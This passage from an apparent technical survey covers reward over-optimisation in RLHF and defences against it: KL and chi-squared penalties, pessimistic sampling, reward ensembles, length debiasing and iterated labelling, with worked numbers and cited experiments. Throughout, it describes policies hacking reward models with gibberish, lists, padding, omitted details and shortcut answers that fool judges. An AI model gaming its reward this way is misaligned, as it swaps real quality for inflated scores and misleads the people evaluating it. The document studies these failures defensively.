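If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, it counts for 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared one. Two invented changes show how much this matters:

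| Change in the policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary answer goes from 30% to 60% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Gibberish goes from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

The KL penalty is smaller for the gibberish than for the harmless change, but the chi-squared penalty is more than 200 times larger for the gibberish. The chi-squared penalty also protects better against heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example, the policy whose reward rose by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

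Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from this measure. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward across the reference policy's responses. Then

(gain in true reward)/SD(true) ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in proxy reward)/SD(proxy) − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where both standard deviations refer to the reference policy. The bound has a short proof:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy.
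2. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error, which has standard deviation 1 and no correlation with the true reward.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average of this error by at most √χ².
4. Subtract the largest possible contribution of the error from the gain in proxy reward, and divide by ρ.

This suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = SD(proxy) · √(1 − ρ²). A better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

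In Gans's example with the good, fair and hack responses, the correlation is 0.88 and the recommended λ is 0.034. The best policy under this penalty gives the good response 95% of the time and the hack 5%. The bound guarantees a true quality of at least 0.834. The actual value is 0.875, slightly above the 0.862 that the KL penalty reached at its best setting. The result still depends on the coefficient. At λ = 0.0028, less than a tenth of the recommended value, the policy gives only the hack.

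The practical difference was small in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, where the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81. The KL score varied by 0.27 between runs, so the difference could easily be chance. The chi-squared score varied by only 0.07, and this greater consistency may be the more useful finding. Both scores are for the best of several coefficients, and the researchers used the same larger reward model, with no human raters, to choose the coefficient and to score the result. They did not train a policy directly on that model because they found that it could be hacked too.

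The differences were larger in tasks where one action affects the next. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses barely changed the distribution of individual actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Training with a KL penalty on actions scored −73,400, no better than the reference policy's −72,600. Training with a chi-squared penalty on the situations and actions that the policy encountered over time scored −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. The two ways of measuring distance are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where a penalty on individual actions may be too weak.

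This broader penalty is harder to apply because it cannot be calculated directly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the divergence from its output.

### Safer selection from many samples

The only control in best-of-n is the number of samples, n, and in Gans's example true quality was already falling beyond n = 4. The simplest hedge is to measure true quality on a set of test prompts and use the n that gives the highest. In 2025, Khalaf and colleagues proposed hedging against the proxy at inference time. This kind of tuning needs true-quality labels, and an n that suits the average prompt may be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

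Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why n is a poor control. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, and let C measure how rarely the reference policy gives the answers of some better policy (C is one plus the chi-squared divergence between them). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-n compared with the better policy is at most roughly

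C/n + ε√n

leaving out constants and logarithms. More samples make a good answer more likely to appear, which shrinks the first term. They also turn up more responses that the reward model overrates, so the second term grows. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the expression gives 0.2 at n = 100 and about 1 at n = 10,000, so by then the guarantee is worthless.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of the restraint. It aims for the policy that maximises the proxy reward minus η times half the chi-squared divergence:

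π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · max(0, r(x, y) − c)/η

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above c, where a KL penalty would make it grow exponentially. No training is necessary:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy, score them, and find the c for which the factor max(0, r − c)/η averages 1.
2. Draw n fresh responses and go through them in order.
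3. Accept each with a probability proportional to its factor, and return the first one accepted.
4. If none passes, return one more random response.

The earlier example with three responses, including gibberish, shows the difference. The reference probabilities were about 90%, 10% and one in a million, and the proxy rewards were 0, 2 and 10.

| Penalty | Plain answer | Better answer | Gibberish |
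|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 1 | 54.2% | 44.5% | 1.3% |
| KL, β = 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Chi-squared, η = 0.5 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.002% |
| Chi-squared, η = 0.1 | 0% | 99.99% | 0.009% |

The two coefficients have different scales, so the rows to compare are those where the plain answer has a similar share. Gibberish would have half the probability only if η fell to about 0.000016.

For a fixed η, the guarantee does not get worse as n grows. Huang and colleagues also prove that, with the right η, the method achieves the smallest shortfall any method can guarantee, up to constants, which best-of-n can't do in general. The right η depends on C and ε, which nobody knows in practice, so η needs tuning.

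They tested the pessimistic method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, using an open reward model and several reference policies. As n increased, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, whereas the pessimistic method's accuracy kept rising or levelled off. Best-of-n may be good enough for someone who can tune n well. The pessimistic method also does worse than it could when the reward model is right, because it often returns a response that isn't the highest-scoring one it has drawn.

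### Flattening extreme scores

Instead of penalising distance, a developer can cap what a high score is worth. A simple choice is to pass the score through the logistic function after subtracting the score of a reference response:

bounded reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference response))

Fu and colleagues proposed bounded reward shaping of this kind in 2025. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the shaped reward is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference response, so it can't exceed 1 however high the original score is.

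| Lead over the reference response | Bounded reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 |

With the plain answer as the reference response, the gibberish's lead over the better answer shrinks from 8 points to 0.12. For a fair comparison, β must also shrink, to 0.095, which gives the better answer the same advantage over the plain one as β = 0.5 did with the raw scores. The optimal policy then produces the better answer 86% of the time, and gibberish falls from 98.7% to 0.003%.

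Bounding works here because the exploit depends on an extreme score. It would have almost no effect in Gans's example, where the hack beats the good response by only 0.02 and the logistic function is nearly straight over such a short range. Bounding also leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same response.

Flattening the reward weakens the incentive to improve answers that are already good. Raising the lead from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016 to the reward, even if the improvement is real. GRPO can partly undo the flattening, because it commonly divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. When every response in a group scores near the ceiling, this division enlarges the small differences again. The method does not require measuring true quality in advance, but the reference response's score and the reward model's scale determine where the flattening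 begins.

### Planning for a wrong reward model

Robust optimisation treats the reward model as uncertain and prepares for the worst plausible error. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), for example, looks for the policy that does best against a reward model chosen by an adversary. Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that protecting the worst-case reward can make a policy too cautious. They minimise worst-case regret, the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy for the same plausible reward model:

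minimise over π: max over plausible rewards s of [best achievable average of s − average of s under π]

For each prompt, a reward is plausible if its differences from the proxy, summed over all possible responses, are within a set limit δ. "Wasserstein" in the paper's title refers to this way of measuring the distance between reward distributions.

Suppose there are only two responses, with proxy rewards of 1 and 0.5, and that δ is 1. Maximising the worst-case reward gives a 50–50 split, because an error can fall on either response and relying too much on one risks a larger loss. Minimising regret gives 75–25. The minimum-regret solution gives each response other than the highest-scoring one a probability of (r − t)/δ, where t is a threshold (0.25 here), and the highest-scoring response receives the rest. As δ grows, the threshold falls and more responses receive some probability.

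A language model can produce far too many responses for this calculation, so the training algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of each sampled response. The bonus is largest for responses with a high proxy reward and a low probability under the current policy. For example, in a group of two responses, one might have a proxy reward of 1.0 and 80% of the group's probability, and the other a proxy reward of 0.8 and 20% of the probability. At the paper's default settings with a fixed budget, their bonuses are 0.46 and 1.88, so the less likely response has the higher total reward. This discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one high-scoring response. In the best version, the budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, since the reward model is probably less reliable farther from that starting point.

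Wang, Liu and Blanchet tested the method on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. A separate, stronger reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxy agreed with it on 85.7% of comparisons.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | KL divergence at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, with growing budget | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

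The results are averages over five runs. The improvement over GRPO is encouraging but less secure than it appears in the table, because the developers used a stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings. That favours a method with more settings when a similar model does the scoring. Quality also declined after the peak, so someone still has to decide when to stop training. No human raters compared the responses.

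The theory doesn't fully explain the improvement either. One theorem shows that minimising regret gives at least as much true reward as protecting the worst case if the proxy ranks every response correctly, but this excludes the harder cases, in which the proxy ranks the wrong response first. The exact solution also doesn't depend on how rare a response was under the reference policy. In Gans's example with δ = 0.05, it would give the hack 70% of the probability. With a very large budget, it would spread probability evenly over every possible string of text, nearly all of them gibberish. In practice the algorithm only reshapes the rewards of responses that the policy already writes, and this probably protects it more than the theory does.

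### What each defence needs

In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, human raters judged policies trained with different KL coefficients. The experiments on constraints, chi-squared penalties and regret used automatic measures or other reward models, and the GSM8K test used an answer key. Setting most of the defences properly also requires some measurement of true quality.

| Defence | What must be known in advance | What it gives up |
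|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stop | Roughly where quality peaks | Good answers that the reference policy rarely gives |
| Constrained RLHF | A threshold for each reward, checked against true quality | Improvement beyond the thresholds |
| Chi-squared penalty | How well the proxy tracks true quality on ordinary responses, or a tuned coefficient | Very rare answers, including excellent ones |
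| Best-of-n with tuned n | True quality at several values of n | Better answers that more samples would have found |
| Pessimistic sampling | A coefficient that suits the reward model's error | The top-scoring response, even when it is the best |
| Bounded reward | A reference response and the scale of the scores | Much of the incentive to improve answers that are already good |
| Regret minimisation | The likely size of the reward model's errors | Some reward, by keeping probability on the runners-up |

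## Training a reward model that is harder to exploit

Limiting the policy leaves the reward model's errors in place. The alternative is to train a reward model that makes fewer errors, or whose errors a policy is less likely to find. Researchers have most often tried ensembles, in which they train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores. If each model overrates different responses, a response that one wrongly scores high should score poorly with the rest.

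### Three ways to combine scores

With k reward models giving scores r₁ to rₖ, the usual choices are

mean score = (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k

worst-case score = the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ

variance-penalised score = mean − λ · variance of the k scores

The coefficient λ sets how much disagreement among the reward models lowers the score. Suppose four reward models score a piece of garbled text 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0, because the fourth model has a flaw that the others lack. The mean is 2.0 and the lowest score is 0.8. The squared differences from the mean are 1.44, 1.00, 0.64 and 9.00, so the variance is 3.02. With λ = 0.5, the penalised score is 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.02 = 0.49.

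The table adds two more invented responses.

| Response | Four scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Sound answer | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Padded list | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.05 | 2.90 | 3.04 |

The mean score ranks the garbled text above the sound answer, while the two conservative scores rank the sound answer higher. All three rules rank the padded list first because all four models overrate it, so there is no disagreement between them to penalise.

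Taking the lowest score also works only if the ensemble members share a zero point. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, so one model may score the responses to a prompt around 0 and another around 10. The lowest score would then always come from the first model, and the second would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) address this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in a pair. The penalty pulls scores of 10 and 11 towards −0.5 and 0.5 and leaves the gap between them nearly unchanged.

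### Gains from five reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels in one version of the data to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

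The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, optimising the worst-case or variance-penalised score caused no over-optimisation, but optimising the mean score did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single reward model.

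The ensembles helped less under PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative scores reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably reducing the gold reward. A policy trained against a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and ended up with a clearly lower gold reward.

Coste and colleagues also recorded how much the ensemble members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% when it optimised the variance-penalised score. So a policy trained on the mean drifts towards responses that some members overrate. Ensembles of four and five members worked about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

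These gains are differences in final score after a fixed amount of optimisation, which puts a single reward model at a disadvantage if the policy trained on it has already passed its peak score. Wang, Liu and Blanchet compared peak scores instead, and neither of the two ensemble methods they tried beat plain GRPO. Part of the benefit of an ensemble is therefore probably that stopping late does less harm.

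### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google looked for errors that all members of an ensemble share. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Versions of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of web text each version saw. They then fine-tuned every version five times on each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay faithful to a news article. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. Labels for the first two tasks came from preference comparisons, not from a gold model.

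The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses as the best of the same 16 candidates more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant answers. The training comparisons left much of the reward model's behaviour undetermined, so that behaviour depended on the random seeds.

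The researchers built ensembles of five reward models, varying either the pretraining seed or only the fine-tuning seed. They judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. With the 3-billion-parameter models and best-of-n, summaries chosen by the mean score of a pretraining-seed ensemble beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 85.3% for a single model.

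Pretraining matters because fine-tuning mostly reuses what the language model already represents. Two reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same features, and wherever the comparisons don't constrain a feature's weight, they tend to extrapolate in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model chose the best of n responses, models with the same pretraining seed also overrated its choices, while models with other pretraining seeds scored them significantly lower. All of Coste and colleagues' ensembles were of the less diverse kind, with members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

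The arithmetic of averaging shows how much this costs. If each member's error has variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces only the part of the error that the models don't share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 36% of a single model's. If the correlation is 0.8, five models reduce it only to 84%, and no number of models would reduce it below 80%.

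During reinforcement learning, the evaluating model's score sometimes fell while the training objective was still rising. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and least with ensembles that varied the pretraining seed, where it occurred only with the smallest reward models. A second judge, a large language model not trained on the comparisons, found more reward hacking than the evaluating model did, so a judge trained on the same data as the proxy evidently misses some of it.

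Even the most diverse ensembles failed to prevent some exploits. In the comparison data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were in list format, but after training with an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. Models trained for faithfulness wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer details that could be wrong.

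Disagreement between reward models is a good warning sign for borderline cases but a poor one for text far from the training data. In the earlier example of a reward model trained only on short answers, many models could fit nearly the same rising line and all give a 500-word answer a very high score. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it. Their study is the better guide to practice because they used real preference data and inspected the outputs.

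### Averaging the parameters

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times the computation and memory of a single model to score a response. Some versions use less of both by sharing one language model and giving each member its own final layer or LoRA adapter (a small set of extra trainable weights). *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a merged reward model, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate final layers.

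In weight averaging, the developer fine-tunes several reward models and averages each parameter across them to produce a single model. This model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Ramé and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 under the name WARM.

When reward models are weighted sums of the same fixed features, averaging their weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging their outputs. In networks with more layers, the two methods give different scores, and the difference can help. For example, five two-layer models might each compute a feature's effect on the score as the product of two weights, one in each layer. All five have learned a useful feature, with both weights equal to 1. One of them has also learned a quirk, for which both its weights are 1 and the other models' weights are 0.

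| | Useful feature | Quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the five scores | 1 | 0.2 |
| Averaging the weights | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

If only one training run has learned something, averaging the models' weights suppresses it much more strongly than averaging their scores does. The same should be true of some label noise that a model memorises by accident.

However, weight averaging works only if the models store the same feature in the same place, which they generally do only when they start from the same pretrained model. Separately pretrained networks may store the same feature in different units, and averaging their weights would scramble the features of both. Weight averaging therefore can't use the variation in pretraining that made Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles stronger. It also doesn't reduce flaws that all the models share, such as scoring lists too highly.

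### Separating quality from length

When developers know which flaw a policy will exploit, they can target it directly. Length is the obvious candidate because much of the reward gain in Singhal and colleagues' runs came from longer responses. In 2024 Chen and colleagues proposed ODIN, a reward model with two output layers on top of the same language model. Training pushes one output to track length as closely as possible and the other to be uncorrelated with it, while also training their sum to predict human choices. The developer then discards the length output and uses only the other for reinforcement learning.

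The effect is close to fitting a straight line that predicts score from answer length, then subtracting the predicted score from each actual score. Suppose a standard reward model scores four answers as follows.

| Length in tokens | Standard score | Score expected from length | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.18 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 2.06 | −0.26 |
| 300 | 3.4 | 2.94 | 0.46 |
| 400 | 3.6 | 3.82 | −0.22 |

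The longest answer gets the highest standard score. Once the length trend is subtracted, the 300-token answer ranks first and the longest ranks third. But if long answers were better because they contained more, the subtraction has removed real quality along with the bias.

It also removes only the bias that someone has identified. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, argue that such corrections generalise poorly beyond the setting they were built for. According to the subtitle of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), mitigations along a single axis "redirect optimization pressure". A policy that can no longer gain reward from length may start using lists or flattery if the reward model overrates those too.

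Changing the training pairs can cover several features at once. A language model edits an existing response to make two kinds of pair. In one kind the responses differ in something that ought to matter, such as a correct or an incorrect date, and the label prefers the correct one. In the other they differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as bullet points, and the label is a tie. With d as the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

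−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the difference between the two scores, d, is 0, and rises to 1.127 when d = 2, so training pushes the scores together. The reward model can't learn this as cleanly from an ordinary dataset, because careful answers also tend to be longer and better formatted.

Someone still has to decide which features are spurious. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues stripped headers and bold type from responses, the stronger reward models' scores fell by more than the proxy's, so labelling the original and edited responses a tie might be an error. The editing model can also change more than the intended feature, and then the pair no longer isolates that feature.

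### Squeezing out irrelevant features

An information bottleneck doesn't need a list of biases. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compresses the language model's representation of a response into a short random code and computes the reward from the code alone. The training loss has two parts:

loss = the usual comparison loss + c · (information in the codes)

The coefficient c is a price per nat of information. In the usual version, each number in the code comes from a normal distribution whose mean m and standard deviation s depend on the response, and its information cost is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution:

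½ · (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A number that does not depend on the response has m = 0 and s = 1 and incurs no penalty. One with m = 2 and s = 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats. Training keeps a feature only if it improves the prediction of human choices by more than its penalty, so the bottleneck removes details that are irrelevant to the labels. These are not always the details that are irrelevant to quality. Length, for example, will often survive because it helps predict which answer people chose.

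Duan and colleagues' Bayesian non-negative reward model takes a related approach but keeps the features separate and readable. It describes each response by 1,024 factors, none of which can be negative, and multiplies them by a shared set of weights that can't be negative either:

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

Here θ is how strongly each factor is active in this response, and Φ is the factor's weight across all responses. Both are random variables with prior distributions that favour values near zero, so only a few factors should be active in any one response, and factors that don't help across the dataset should end up with almost no weight. This adds 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

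One advantage is that people can inspect the factors. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 label some of them using the responses that activated them most. Factor 343 responds most strongly to the refusal "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" when the question is how to blow up a balloon. GPT-5 described the factor as low-quality or misplaced safety behaviour. Its weight is 0.0302, among the 20 largest, and because no factor can subtract from the score, it raises the refusal's score by about 0.03 when it should lower it. This error is small, but it would have been hidden in an ordinary reward model.

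### Benchmark accuracy and results under optimisation

Duan and colleagues tested their reward model on fixed sets of comparisons and by optimising policies against it. The table gives accuracy on the fixed sets for models with 2 billion parameters trained on 40,000 comparisons. The HHH Alignment and RewardBench benchmarks contain comparisons from other sources.

| Reward model | Held-out comparisons | HHH Alignment | RewardBench |
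|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| InfoRM | 71.6% | 83.9% | 71.2% |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2% | 83.6% | 72.5% |

On comparisons in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 for the standard model to 0.123 for the Bayesian one. These are clear improvements, but the tests did not optimise a policy against the reward model, and they can reveal little about how well it would withstand that. The ensemble, for example, gained less than a point on RewardBench, although ensembles helped substantially when Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. optimised against them.

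The evidence from optimisation is more mixed. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 samples, a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the Bayesian model's chosen responses highest and the standard model's lowest. But the developers of the scoring model had trained it on the same preference dataset as the proxies, so it and the proxies may share errors.

Duan and colleagues then used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter policies and tested them on eight tasks, including school mathematics, programming and trivia. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the policies before PPO, but the individual scores in the same table average to gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two-thirds of the 7.5-point gain comes from one trivia test, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. A jump that large after training on general instructions more likely reflects a change in how the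 policy presents its answers than in what it knows. For the other policy, four of the five rival methods in the table have a higher average.

In the only human evaluation, two experts compared 50 pairs of responses from the trained policy and the original Llama model. One preferred the trained policy in 52% of pairs and the original in 42%, a difference that could easily be chance. The other preferred the trained policy in 50% and the original in 20%. The rest were ties. Beating the original model shows that the training helped, but not that a standard reward model would have helped less.

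### Reward models that write out a judgement

The reward models described so far return only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score or naming the better response. It can work through a calculation, compare a claim with a source, or follow new instructions without retraining, and people can read its reasons. These abilities don't guarantee that it ranks responses more accurately. In a RewardBench comparison that Duan and colleagues reproduce, a generative judge with 70 billion parameters scored 92.7% and GPT-4o scored 86.7%, while an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 93.1%.

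A rubric splits the judgement into specific criteria that the judge can check one at a time. The score is the summed weights of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the summed weights of all the criteria. Here is an invented rubric for the post about the man who wanted to learn gymnastics, applied to the over-optimised summary from Stiennon and colleagues.

| Criterion | Weight | Over-optimised summary |
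|---|---|---|
| Identifies the writer | 1 | Yes |
| Mentions that he wants to learn gymnastics | 3 | Yes |
| Adds nothing that is absent from the post | 3 | No |
| Uses plain English | 1 | No |

The summary scores 4 out of 8, and the rubric shows which points it lost and why. Stating the requirements also makes it harder for one attractive feature to outweigh everything else. But a response that copied the whole post would score 8, because no criterion requires brevity. The policy can exploit the omission of any requirement the rubric's writer forgot, and it can also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without fulfilling its purpose.

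The judge is still a learned model with weaknesses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists two familiar ones: judges favour text written by models like themselves, and the order of two responses affects their choice. DeepSeek guarded against the order effect by repeating judgements with the responses in random order.

In 2025 Zhao and colleagues reported that language models used as judges to check responses against a known correct answer sometimes accepted responses containing only a colon or an opening line such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". A policy in training is likely to find this shortcut because such responses are far easier to produce than a solution. Developers can use a simple program to reject responses with no final answer before the judge sees them, and can add empty responses to the judge's training data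 as examples of failure, but these measures only close loopholes that are already known.

### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy

Even a reward model that makes no ranking errors can be a poor one to train against. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, which depends only on the order of its scores, from its reward variance, which measures how spread out its scores are over the responses that the current policy tends to give.

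Suppose a policy gives a good response about half the time, a fair one about half the time, and gibberish once in a million responses. Two hypothetical reward models score these responses as follows.

| Reward model | Good | Fair | Gibberish | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.50 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0001 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

Reinforcement learning raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. The good response is only 0.01 above average under A, but 0.5 above under B. With small updates and no KL penalty, the policy therefore takes 50 times as long under A as under B to reach any given share of good responses. Stretching A's scores to fill the range from −1 to 1 would barely help, because the gap between gibberish and everything else takes up nearly all of that range. With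 a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy under A gives the good response only 55% of the time, however long training lasts. B's error in scoring gibberish does no harm here, because the policy almost never writes any and the good response still scores higher.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy, and it covers ordinary language models that generate one token at a time. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This second result assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for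 every possible response, and it shows only that such a pair of reward models exists. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that training on a proxy with higher variance could give better results than training on the true reward.

High variance in a reward model's scores can help a policy learn faster, but it doesn't make the scores accurate. If B had scored gibberish at 1.5, training would have pushed the policy towards gibberish, however widely B's scores were spread. A policy that learns quickly at first can still end up over-optimising if nobody stops the run.

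Two of the defences in this section narrow the spread of scores, which removes some useful signal along with error. Averaging an ensemble narrows the spread wherever the members disagree, and removing the part of the score that depends on length narrows it further. Coste and colleagues had to double the number of PPO steps for their largest reward models because the policies learned more slowly. The narrower spread could explain this, though they did not trace the cause.

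Developers can measure reward variance before training by scoring a few hundred of the policy's own responses, without human labels. The result applies only to that policy. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that separates one policy's responses well can give nearly equal scores to another policy's responses, so developers can't tell from a published accuracy figure which reward model will suit a particular policy.

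## Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes

A reward model trained only once becomes less reliable because optimisation moves the policy away from the kinds of response that labellers compared. *CoRe* (2026) identifies the same problem in video generation, where a fixed reward model gets no supervision on the new kinds of output that optimisation produces.

*Cooper* (2025) shows the effect in training on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, test accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With a reward model that was updated along with the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The first run had reached about the same accuracy before its collapse, so the updates mainly prevented a drop in accuracy.

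The direct remedy is to repeat the whole process in rounds:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Ask people which response in each pair is better.
3. Train a new reward model on the new labels, usually together with the old ones.
4. Optimise a policy against it, then return to step 1.

The earlier gibberish example shows why collecting fresh labels can work. The reference policy writes gibberish once in a million responses, so 1,000 pairs from it will almost certainly contain none. Optimisation at β = 0.5 raises the share of gibberish to 98.7%. Of 1,000 pairs from the optimised policy, about 26 compare gibberish with a readable answer, and a new reward model can learn from those. If it lowers the score for gibberish from 10 to 0, the optimal policy at the same β gives the better answer 86% of the time, up from 1%.

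The other 974 or so pairs compare gibberish with gibberish, and the reward model learns almost nothing from them, so waiting for a collapse before collecting labels is wasteful. Pairing each new response with one from an older policy also helps, since nearly all the pairs would then be informative.

### Weekly retraining with human labels

Anthropic used such rounds early on. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The researchers had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one test, they trained separate reward models on two halves of the data and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed for about 150,000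 training samples, after which the model used to optimise the policy gave higher scores than the other.

Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of high-scoring responses in the comparisons. For about five weeks they had crowdworkers talk to policies that were updated roughly weekly, and collected 22,000 comparisons. They mixed these with 96,000 older ones, and in each round trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, which would narrow the new data, so they deployed several versions at once.

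The crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to earlier ones, but these models had also been trained with about 20% more data and better settings. The researchers therefore trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's dataset contained only responses from the initial model, while the other's drew equally on the initial model, best-of-n sampling and the reinforcement learning policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

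These human judgements are good evidence that the source of the labels matters as well as their number. But they compare only one pair of runs, on helpfulness alone, and a third of the mixture came from best-of-n. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably got better during the project, which would favour the later labels.

Fresh labels also get harder to learn from as the policy improves, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than two ordinary ones. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the initial model's responses, 70% between best-of-n responses and 67% between responses from the reinforcement learning policies.

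### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how over-optimisation changes from round to round. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their proxy reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. In each of four rounds, it labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained with PPO for 6,000 steps under a very weak KL penalty. Nearly all results are averaged over eight random seeds.

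They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | Latest round only; a sample from all rounds; everything so far | Everything so far |
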